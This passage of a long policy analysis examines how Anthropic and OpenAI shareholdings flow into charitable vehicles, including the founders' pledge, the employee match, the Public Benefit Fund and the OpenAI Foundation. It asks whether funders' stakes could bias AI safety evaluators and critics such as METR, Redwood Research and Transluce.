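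Recusal during a job search would be less burdensome and better targeted. US federal employees must already stay out of decisions that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. Coefficient Giving could ask staff to declare applications to AI companies, if it doesn't already, just as they declare friendships and former employers. It could then take those applicants off grants that affect the companies. This would cover the staff with the most immediate reason to please a company such as Anthropic, though not those who hope to work there but haven't applied.

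A funder could also bar former employees from lobbying it about grants for a year after they leave. That would limit favours between old colleagues while leaving people free to change jobs. An exception could let Trefethen and his former colleagues keep sharing information about medical research, where the risk of a favour to OpenAI is small and two large funders could easily both pay for the same work.

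## Charitable money that comes from Anthropic and OpenAI

Many employees of AI companies are becoming large donors, so they can influence which safety work gets money without joining a foundation. Anthropic expects to dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the "public good", according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Those shares would be worth about $400 billion at the early December share price.

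Very little of the $400 billion has reached a working charity yet, and most of it will probably go to causes other than AI safety. But even a small part would make Anthropic's founders, staff and directors the main funders of people who study the company's risks.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Dario Amodei gave his reasons in a January essay, which Sataua (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. He thinks people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and he worries about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

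The pledge doesn't bind Anthropic's founders. In its S-1, Anthropic calls their promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*) and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. A founder could wait until retirement to give, change their mind, or keep the promise by moving shares to a foundation they run.

People who study philanthropy mostly expect the founders to keep their promises to give. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give little at first because they are busy, but that these founders will eventually follow through because they have nothing else to do with so much money. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, also expects them to keep most of their promises. Émile Torres, another critic, is more doubtful and points out that people's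 values change over time.

Delay would matter even if every founder eventually paid in full. A charity hoping for its first grant has to stay in the donor's favour until the donor decides, whereas one that already has its grant risks only the next one by criticising the donor. A promise that the founders can withdraw therefore gives them more influence over charities than a completed gift would. Nothing suggests that the founders intend this, but they have the influence either way.

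### What the pledge is worth

The founders own about 1.69 billion shares. The S-1 doesn't state the total number, but Lichtenberg estimates it from the 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into its charitable fund, which it says are 5% of the company. That makes about 16.9 billion shares in all, counting those that employees and lenders had a right to acquire. The pledge then comes to:

- 1.69 billion ÷ 16.9 billion = 10% of the company
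- 80% of 10% = 8% of the company
- 8% of the $1.5 trillion IPO valuation = $120 billion

Counting shares gives a slightly lower figure. Eighty percent of 1.69 billion shares at the IPO price of $83 is $112 billion, the figure that Pollard (2026) gives in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The lower figure is better because it accounts for the more than a billion new shares that Anthropic issued in the IPO and a private sale alongside it, which reduced the founders' stake to about 9.4%.

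Either figure is right only if all seven founders keep the pledge, they still own the shares when they give, and selling so many doesn't push the price down. The count also includes some stock options, which cost money to exercise. It leaves out Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder but who isn't one of the seven in the S-1. His stake is not public.

The share price makes a much bigger difference than any of this. Shares fell as low as $73.85 in late November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). That price implies a company value of about $1.3 trillion, well above the roughly $1 trillion that Nolan reported for the same week. On the morning of 4 December, the price reached a record $124.17 and then fell to $114.44, according to TMTPost's Chinese market report *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. The founders'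 pledge was worth about $100 billion at the November low and $155 billion at the latest price.

The founders would keep the other 20%, worth about $5.5 billion each at $114.44. A founder who fulfills the pledge will therefore still have a large personal interest in Anthropic's success.

None of them can give much away soon. Their lock-up, the period after an IPO in which insiders agree not to sell or transfer shares, lasts up to a year. Canelakes reports that the lock-up could end sooner, after Anthropic publishes its third-quarter 2027 results, and that some of their shares could become available after about 180 days.

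### Employee donations and the company match

About half of Anthropic's employees have promised shares to charity through a programme in which the company adds more shares. In job advertisements from 2023, Anthropic offered to add three shares for every one an employee gave, on up to half of the employee's equity. In later advertisements, it reduced this to one for one, on up to a quarter of the equity.

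For an employee with 1,000 shares who gives the maximum, the change looks like this:

| Terms | Employee gives | Anthropic adds | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-for-1, up to half | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 1-for-1, up to a quarter | 250 | 250 | 500 |

TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring in about $53 billion in matching shares, at a price of about $95. These figures also give a rough idea of who will control the money. If *s* is the fraction of pledged shares on the older terms, then

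3*s* + (1 − *s*) = 53 ÷ 23

which makes *s* about 0.65. Pledges on the older terms, together with their match, come to about $60 billion of the $76 billion total. If the estimate is right, nearly four-fifths of this money began with people who joined Anthropic early, when it was small and its ties to effective altruism were closest.

The match cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses, according to *Five Percent, If* (2026), an analysis by Token Runner, a site that discloses it is built with Anthropic's Claude. That is far below $53 billion partly because it covers only 2025, when the shares were worth much less. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the charitable expense as non-cash. Anthropic pays in new shares, so the other shareholders bear the cost by owning a slightly smaller fraction of the company. On TechCrunch's numbers,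 the match would take about 3% of the company.

Shareholders who bought in the IPO could read about the match beforehand and decide whether the price was still fair. Employees, however, can direct several times what they give up. An early employee who pledges $10 million of shares can direct $40 million to charity, assuming the company's matching shares go to the same place as the employee's.

Some employees have had cash to give since February, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Pollard reports that many can't sell or donate most of their remaining shares until spring 2027.

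### Donor-advised funds and the votes Amodei kept

Many of these donors will probably use donor-advised funds. A donor gives shares to a charity that runs the fund, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which nonprofits should get the money. The charity running the fund legally owns the shares and can refuse a recommendation, but it rarely does if the recipient is a legitimate nonprofit.

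The law sets no deadline for spending the money, so it can stay in the account for decades. The accounts also make conflicts of interest harder to see. A safety organisation's records may show a grant from a large financial firm's charitable arm without showing that an Anthropic engineer recommended it. Private foundations, by contrast, must publish their grants every year.

Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, worth about $526 million at the latest price, into donor-advised funds. That is roughly 2% of what he would otherwise own, a small start on his 80% pledge. He still votes these shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies, filed with the S-1, that give him the votes of charities that hold Anthropic stock.

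The votes hardly matter, since they amount to less than 0.03% of the company's shares and the founders already control the general vote through their special share. Amodei may have kept these votes only because the charities had no interest in using them. The arrangement would matter more if all the founders copied it, because charities would then own about 7.5% of Anthropic and be unable to vote against its management on anything.

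Like Moskovitz with his Anthropic stake, Amodei can't spend the $526 million on himself, but he can recommend twice as much in grants if the share price doubles.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own charitable fund on 18 October, eight days before filing its S-1. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations" as possible uses, and mentions workers who lose out to AI. The fund's shares were worth about $97 billion at the latest price. If it were an independent foundation, it would be among the largest in the world.

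The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Because Anthropic owns the fund, it still controls the shares and, for accounting purposes, treats them as if they didn't exist. Moving the shares into the fund cost shareholders nothing, but they will bear a cost when the fund gives shares away or sells them.

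Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides what the fund pays out and to whom. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its members. Anthropic explains in the S-1 that, as directors of a public benefit corporation, they have to balance the public good against shareholders' financial interests. Unlike a charity's directors, who have no shareholders, they would have to consider those interests even when deciding whether to fund research that might hurt sales.

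The fund can also grow. The board may add up to 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the $83 IPO price. The milestones are:

| Milestone | Share price | Fund's approximate maximum share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $83.00 | 5% |
| 1.5 × IPO price | $124.50 | 7% |
| 2.25 × IPO price | $186.75 | 9% |
| 3.375 × IPO price | $280.13 | 11% |

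The record price on 4 December was 33 cents below the milestone in the second row, but a brief peak above it wouldn't count. Under the S-1 rule quoted by Token Runner, the closing price must be above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and the average over the last ten days must also be above it. The board can also decline to add anything.

Anthropic contrasts this with the escalating share awards that other technology companies give their executives. Boards give those awards to make executives want a higher share price. But a charity that expects money from the fund would have the same incentive, and each milestone would strengthen it.

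Several of the fund's safeguards are only promises. Anthropic has said that it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but it didn't repeat this in the S-1, where a false statement would carry more legal risk. It announced the 5% as "subject to stockholder approval" and later reported in the S-1 that it had contributed the shares, without mentioning a vote. State attorneys general supervise the assets of US charities, but not those of a company's subsidiary.

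Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, so these gaps may be temporary. The S-1 allows Anthropic to donate the shares, and an independent foundation would be the obvious recipient. The fund's shares carry no general vote while Anthropic holds them, but shares of this class usually gain that vote when they pass to an unaffiliated owner. A foundation that received all of them would be a substantial voting shareholder.

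### Where the money may go

Together, the founders' pledge, the employees' shares with their match, and the fund were worth about $340 billion at the latest price. According to Smith, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe predicted in May that the IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of these assets every year, as she assumed, they would give $37 billion a year, or about 6% of what Americans gave to all charities in 2025.

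Applying her 10% to Anthropic's $340 billion gives $34 billion a year. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.7 billion a year from Anthropic's wealth alone, about three times what all the funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. The twentieth is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much the donors will give to safety.

Some donors have already changed their plans. Jeff Kaufman, who directs pandemic detection work at the nonprofit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that if a great deal of money is about to reach the same charities, a dollar does more good now than it will later. He also pointed out that although Anthropic's shares could lose most of their value, nobody could make charities return gifts of them, as FTX's estate did with FTX money, because the donors acquired the shares honestly.

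Most of Anthropic's own gifts so far have had little to do with monitoring AI companies. The company has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million to a donor-advised fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The fellowship may also win Anthropic some customers. The first recipients of the Bay Area money included a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy programme.

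New donors with full-time jobs will need advice, and Coefficient Giving wants to provide it. It changed its name from Open Philanthropy partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures, and it now lets outside donors join its separate funds for causes such as AI safety and global health. On its website, it seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Coefficient Giving told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from outside donors in the last few years for its global health and wellbeing work. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services for AI safety.

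Smith calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the new money. When he asked Alexander Berger about the impression that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He added that his organisation doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between the two companies' chief executives. Berger also said he had "basically no idea" how much money to expect, because Anthropic's donors are many separate individuals.

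Berger is right that most of the money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Coefficient Giving gives the equity from its own AI investments to a malaria charity, which would also be odd for an "Anthropic Foundation" to do. Berger's claim about personal stakes is less convincing, given the couple's Anthropic shares and Karnofsky's marriage.

The search for new donors adds another conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving wants Anthropic's employees to trust it with their money, and a grant to a group that accuses Anthropic of recklessness could put some of them off. An adviser that has to win clients has more reason to worry about this than a foundation funded by one committed couple. Outside donors would make Coefficient Giving less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, which is healthy, but if most of the new donors work at one company, it will depend on that company's employees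 instead.

It could reduce the risk by giving new donors to a fund no say over particular grants, and by publishing how much of each fund comes from employees of AI companies. It could also decline those employees' money for grants to groups that evaluate the companies, and keep funding that work with money from Good Ventures, though that money has its own tie to Anthropic.

### The OpenAI Foundation

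OpenAI's charitable money takes a different form because a charity owned the company before it had shareholders. In the restructuring of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation will also get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A funding round in early 2026 valued OpenAI's existing shares at $730 billion, and 26% of that is about $190 billion.

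The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but the two boards have almost the same members. At the restructuring, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee that can block the release of OpenAI models it considers unsafe. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors weren't on the company's board.

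The overlap between the foundation's and the company's directors lets the charity see what the company is doing, and OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission when they make decisions about safety and security. But the people responsible for OpenAI's commercial success also choose who gets the foundation's grants. A director who thinks a critic has treated the company unfairly will still think so when the foundation decides on grants.

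The foundation promised at the restructuring to spend $25 billion on health and on "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI, but set no deadline. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. It put Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, in charge of AI resilience, and named biosecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people as early priorities. Berger told Smith that resilience is one of the areas where the foundation and Coefficient Giving overlap most.

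Outsiders know much more about the foundation's other giving. It has announced $40.5 million for more than 200 community nonprofits, and Jacob Trefethen's team makes separate grants for health data. The foundation has not published a list of its AI safety grants, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them went to an organisation that criticises OpenAI.

OpenAI's critics have some reason to be wary of it. In 2025, during the company's litigation with Musk, its lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring, including Encode and The Midas Project, and asked about their funding. The OpenAI Foundation didn't send the subpoenas, but its board had nearly the same members as the company's.

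### Who could refuse a grant to a critic

| Source of money | Approximate value | Who chooses the recipients | Who could shut out a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $155 billion | Each founder, or people the founder hires | Seven people, each for their own part |
| Employees' shares and the match | $92 billion | Each employee, usually through a donor-advised fund | No single person |
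| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $97 billion | Anthropic's board, for now | The board |
| OpenAI Foundation | $190 billion in early 2026 | The foundation's directors and staff | The foundation's board |

A critic of Anthropic seeking funding has the best chance with the company's employees. They disagree with one another, some of them think the company is moving too fast, and one generous engineer could fund a small organisation for years. Donor-advised funds allow anonymous grants, so the engineer's manager wouldn't have to know. This anonymity would protect the donor, though it also hides conflicts of interest from the public.

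The advantage disappears if the employees all take the same advice. If a thousand people give through two or three advisers, a few dozen grantmakers in effect make the decisions, and most of them know each other and share a view of AI risk. Coefficient Giving has asked for other funders to correct its blind spots, which employees would not do if they just gave to its funds.

Groups that want to stop companies like Anthropic from building more powerful AI may get little even from independent-minded employees. Transformer doubts that PauseAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or Evitable will get much of this money. Employees may sincerely think a pause is a bad idea, but they would also lose a lot of money if one happened. Transformer also expects industry-friendly groups that oppose regulation to miss out, which suggests that employees' beliefs about AI explain at least part of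 the pattern.

The Public Benefit Fund is the easiest source to fix, because Anthropic hasn't settled how to govern it. Anthropic could let people with no role or shares in the company choose the grants. It could also set aside a fixed sum for research on frontier AI companies, which the board couldn't cut when it disliked the results. If that sum were held in cash or a diversified fund, the research budget wouldn't depend on Anthropic's share price. Some evaluators would still refuse the money because it came from Anthropic, but critics willing to accept it would have a funder that Anthropic couldn't tell to drop them.

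## Does funders' Anthropic wealth compromise evaluators and critics?

Many of the groups that test Anthropic's models or criticise the company depend on donations, and some of the largest donors to AI safety own Anthropic shares. Bass concluded that METR, an evaluator whose staff have worked inside Anthropic, "cannot afford to disrupt" the growth of Good Ventures' stake. Stan (2026) made the same point more calmly in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writing that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

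The charge has four steps:

1. The funder's assets depend on Anthropic's value.
2. Evaluators and advocacy groups depend on the funder.
3. They know this, and expect to lose money if they criticise Anthropic.
4. They therefore soften their findings, or keep quiet, in Anthropic's favour.

Each step relies on the ones before it. If each is 70% likely given the earlier ones, the whole argument has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Evaluators could still favour Anthropic for other reasons, such as friendship or shared beliefs, even if the argument about money fails.

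### How much the funder would lose

Bass claims that if Anthropic went under, many of the organisations that fund METR would too. That is wrong about Good Ventures Foundation. Even if its Anthropic stake is worth $7.7 billion, as Bass says, its other assets seem to be worth about $9.6 billion. If the stake became worthless, the foundation could still give away $480 million a year at a 5% payout, which is more than it spent on charity in the year to June 2024.

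A crash in Anthropic's value would still hurt AI safety groups. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants to more than double in 2026, and groups that have hired people because of that growth would be in a difficult position if it stopped. Other AI-related investments might well fall at the same time.

But one critical report is unlikely to make Anthropic's share price crash. A grantee, like the employers of Anthropic's trustees, risks much less from a small fall in the price than from offending the people who choose the grants. The shares matter mainly because they give those people a reason to take offence.

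### Who pays for Redwood and METR

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, clearly depends on Coefficient Giving. Stan describes Redwood as running on Coefficient's $36 million grant from November 2025, which few other donors could replace.

However, the breach that Redwood helped to analyse in 2026 was OpenAI's. A funder with Anthropic shares might profit from a harsh verdict on Anthropic's main rival. If Redwood had wanted to protect its funder's investments, it would have had a reason to be too severe.

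Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the evaluators' own standards deal poorly with this kind of conflict. He examined AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. AEF-1 prohibits the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but allows a competitor to do so if the evaluator discloses any shares the competitor holds. Two American heart associations are stricter about the panels that write their medical guidelines. Panelists with ties to the maker of a competing product can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

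Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, a company Anthropic invested in during April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of the outside assessors it would embed in its operations. Anthropic may therefore own part of a company that is assessing its rival, though nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

METR's funding is quite different from Redwood's. METR names 17 donors or groups of donors, and neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is among them. Either may have given something, since METR also has supporters it doesn't name, but the list doesn't support Bass's claim that METR depends on Good Ventures' shares. METR's first large institutional funding came from the Audacious Project, which is housed at TED, the conference organisation. Its other backers include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security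 Institute.

Some of the donors METR does name have links to Anthropic shares:

| Source of METR's money | Link to Anthropic shares |
|---|---|
| Grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, its original donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round; Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in the same round, joined him as a donor in 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Its co-founder Eric Schmidt also invested in that round |
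| Individuals from Jane Street | The firm bought $100 million of Anthropic shares from FTX's estate in 2024 |

Any of these people and firms may have sold shares since. METR doesn't publish how much each donor gave, so outsiders can't work out how much of its budget comes from people who would gain if Anthropic did well. Even if the fraction is large, these donors make their decisions separately, and METR could probably survive losing one of them. Another of its named donors, the investor Geoff Ralston, has publicly signed a statement that Anthropic is not a safe company.

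Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, depends on Coefficient Giving more than METR appears to. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which brought that year's total to about $26 million. Epoch AI also accepts money from large AI companies, as Transformer reports, which gives it another, more direct conflict of interest.

### Do METR's gift rules cover a foundation that owns the shares?

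METR has become stricter about gifts over time. In an earlier fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR would accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and would keep such gifts below half of its funding. By March 2026, METR had told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It added that it was generally much stricter than this in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

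METR's current rule, in *Why donate?*, excludes all donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR also says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. But it does use a significant amount of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for use of their models. These are a benefit from the companies it studies, because METR would otherwise have to pay for them or do less research.

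Applied to several possible donors, METR's published rules give some odd results:

| Possible donor | Do the rules exclude the gift? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, or the public benefit fund it owns | Yes |
| An Anthropic engineer giving $1,000 | Yes |
| A donor-advised fund following that engineer's recommendation | Yes, because the employee directs the gift |
| A former Anthropic employee who kept her shares | Apparently not |
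| A foundation with billions of dollars of Anthropic shares | No |

METR's rules depend on where a donor works and don't cover what a donor owns. The engineer's $1,000 could hardly influence anyone, while a foundation with far more to gain or lose from Anthropic's share price could give METR millions. METR might decline such a gift, given how cautious it says it is in practice, but its published rules don't require it to.

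Starting with employers makes sense because an employee may make decisions that METR has to judge, and METR can easily find out where someone works. Share ownership is harder to check and much more common. Now that Anthropic is listed, anyone with an index fund may soon own a little of it, so METR would have few donors left if it refused everyone with a financial interest.

Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, has a definition that would help in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It promises not to hold "direct equity" in AI developers, a term that excludes diversified funds. Transluce could also ask whether its largest donors hold direct equity, but its policy doesn't include that question. The policy requires Transluce to disclose money from AI developers and their staff. It counts the OpenAI Foundation as a developer because much the same people govern the foundation and the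 company, but a separate foundation with a large Anthropic stake doesn't count as one.

Unlike METR, Transluce accepts donations from AI company employees and publishes the share of its revenue they provide. In 2025, 32% came from Anthropic employees and another 6% from OpenAI employees. Readers may trust Transluce less than METR as a result, but they can see how large these ties are. METR's indirect ties are much harder to measure.

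The wider standards have the same gap. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic's scaling policy also requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. According to Transformer, Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

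METR has a broader test for conflicts among its own staff. It asks them whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if every detail of the conflict were published. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies this test to evaluators' funding. He expects the objection that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and replies that the structure still matters because the public has to be able to trust the result.

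He is right that a charity in the middle doesn't remove the conflict. But the test is whether trust would fall materially, which depends on amounts that METR could publish. It could state what fraction of its income comes from donors who have, say, more than a tenth of their assets in a company it assesses. Most reasonable people would stop worrying if that figure were 3%, but would have good reason to worry if it were 60%.

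### Elmore's charge against Coefficient Giving

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US believes that Coefficient Giving refuses to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic. In the Transformer article that quotes her, Coefficient Giving discusses its work with new donors but doesn't answer the accusation. It came closest to answering in 2025, when it admitted that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding".

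Her case is weak evidence that grantees are afraid to speak, because she has no Coefficient Giving grant to lose and she criticises Anthropic constantly. If she is right about the reason for the refusal, the harm is that a group calling for a halt to frontier AI stays small while groups with milder demands can hire. A funder could skew the debate this way without threatening anyone or changing any grantee's research.

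This charge differs from Bass's and is in some ways more worrying, because evaluators could protect themselves against threats by finding more donors but could do nothing about critics who never got started.

### The groups that did not sign

*The MisAnthropic Statement* began gathering signatures on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The one-paragraph statement accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It ends by declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power. The Center for AI Safety led the effort and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Six days later, the statement had over 1,000 signatures, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

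Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, has said that some groups privately supported the statement but were afraid to sign it. If true, this would be direct evidence for the third step of the argument. But he is reporting what others told him, and as the organiser he has a reason to attribute missing signatures to fear rather than disagreement. He has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals.

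Even if groups told him exactly this, their fear could have had several causes. Signing might annoy a funder, but it might also end a group's access to Anthropic's unreleased models, upset friends who work there, or make it harder for staff to get jobs. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, emphasises causes like these. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Funding from someone with no Anthropic shares would solve neither problem.

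Other groups may have chosen not to sign because they disagreed with the statement. It accuses Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation, which some of them don't believe. The signers also have very different aims. They include Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, and Elmore, who wants to stop it. Evaluators have another reason not to sign, because publicly calling a company unsafe would make their next assessment of it look prejudged.

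The people who did sign show that fear is not universal. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie of the French Center for AI Security, and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project. Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars to Soares's institute and to Hendrycks's center in earlier years. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and president of the Future of Life Institute, also signed, although their co-founder Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

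These signatories may have had the least to lose by signing, though. The Future of Life Institute has a large endowment from a cryptocurrency donor, and PauseAI US had already been refused. None of the roughly 90 signatories displayed on the statement's website is from METR, Redwood Research, Transluce or Epoch AI. Their absence would be expected if those groups were afraid, but also if they simply thought that evaluators shouldn't sign such statements.

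Anthropic has sometimes responded to criticism in a friendly way. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode published a list of the company's recent failings, including its decision to drop its commitment to pause development. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply from Dario Amodei, who thanked Calvin, conceded that some of the failings he listed were mistakes, and wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". This should reassure critics a little about Amodei, but it doesn't show what a foundation will do when a grant comes up for renewal. Foundations make that decision in private and don't have to explain it.

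### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's work is the best available evidence on whether evaluators' findings shift, because it has assessed Anthropic's safety claims several times. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little danger of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) released the review in May in two versions, the original and one updated for changes Anthropic was expected to make, with an appendix on their differences.

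METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had been less certain in the private version it shared with METR. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it said that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

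METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

METR published a longer study on the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and going through internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. Bak-Coleman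 found in METR's disclosures that one of the assessors was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

All this came out two weeks before the largest IPO in history. An evaluator trying to protect its donors' Anthropic shares would presumably not have reported then that the company had understated something to the public.

But the November findings are a poor test of whether METR would publish something that hurt the value of those shares. Investors may like to hear that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, even if people worried about safety don't. The finding most likely to hurt the company would have been that its models posed a serious risk of catastrophe, and METR found the opposite. METR may well have been correct, but an honest evaluator of low-risk models would write much the same report as a timid evaluator of somewhat riskier ones. Both would criticise the reasoning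 and accept the conclusion.

Readers also can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and had negotiated the right to reveal when redactions mattered. The February review is somewhat better evidence of METR's independence, because METR told Anthropic outright that the company's argument didn't support its conclusion.

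### Why neither kind of evidence settles it

Some invented numbers show how little a critical report or a missing signature proves. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that METR is compromised or independent. An independent METR would publish criticism like November's 80% of the time, and a compromised one, which still has a reputation to keep up, would do so 50% of the time. After reading the criticism, the chance that METR is compromised falls to

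0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 38%

Now take a group that didn't sign the MisAnthropic statement, and suppose it was equally likely to be afraid or unafraid of its funder. A frightened group would stay away 95% of the time, but an unafraid one might also do so 80% of the time, since most organisations never sign most open letters. The chance that the group was afraid rises only to

0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 54%

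A comparison between groups would be much more useful than either. Bak-Coleman points to research on the pharmaceutical industry, where reviewers have compared large numbers of drug and device studies according to who paid for them. Those that the manufacturer sponsored reached favourable conclusions more often. Something similar might work for AI evaluators. Several of them would assess the same safety claims from Anthropic and from OpenAI, and readers who didn't know which evaluator or company was involved would score how severe each assessment was. The results might look like this, with higher scores for harsher assessments:

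| Evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those whose main funders own Anthropic shares | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Those whose funders own none | 5 | 6 | −1 |

Both groups are easier on Anthropic here, perhaps because its claims really are better supported. The evaluators with shareholding funders are easier on it by one extra point, and that point is the part that needs explaining. In symbols, it is

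(*A*₁ − *O*₁) − (*A*₂ − *O*₂) = −1

where *A* and *O* are the scores for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the numbers mark the two groups of evaluators. Subtracting OpenAI's score removes any general tendency of a group to be harsh or lenient.

The extra point could still come from shared belief. Donors who bought Anthropic shares because they admired the company would probably also fund evaluators who admire it. The best test would be whether evaluators become harsher on Anthropic after a funder sells its shares. If they did, the money probably mattered, because the sale alone wouldn't change their beliefs.

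There are also very few evaluators to compare, and those without philanthropic funding have conflicts of their own. For example, Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture doesn't need grants from Coefficient Giving, but it sells clients services that use Claude, so it isn't a neutral point of comparison.

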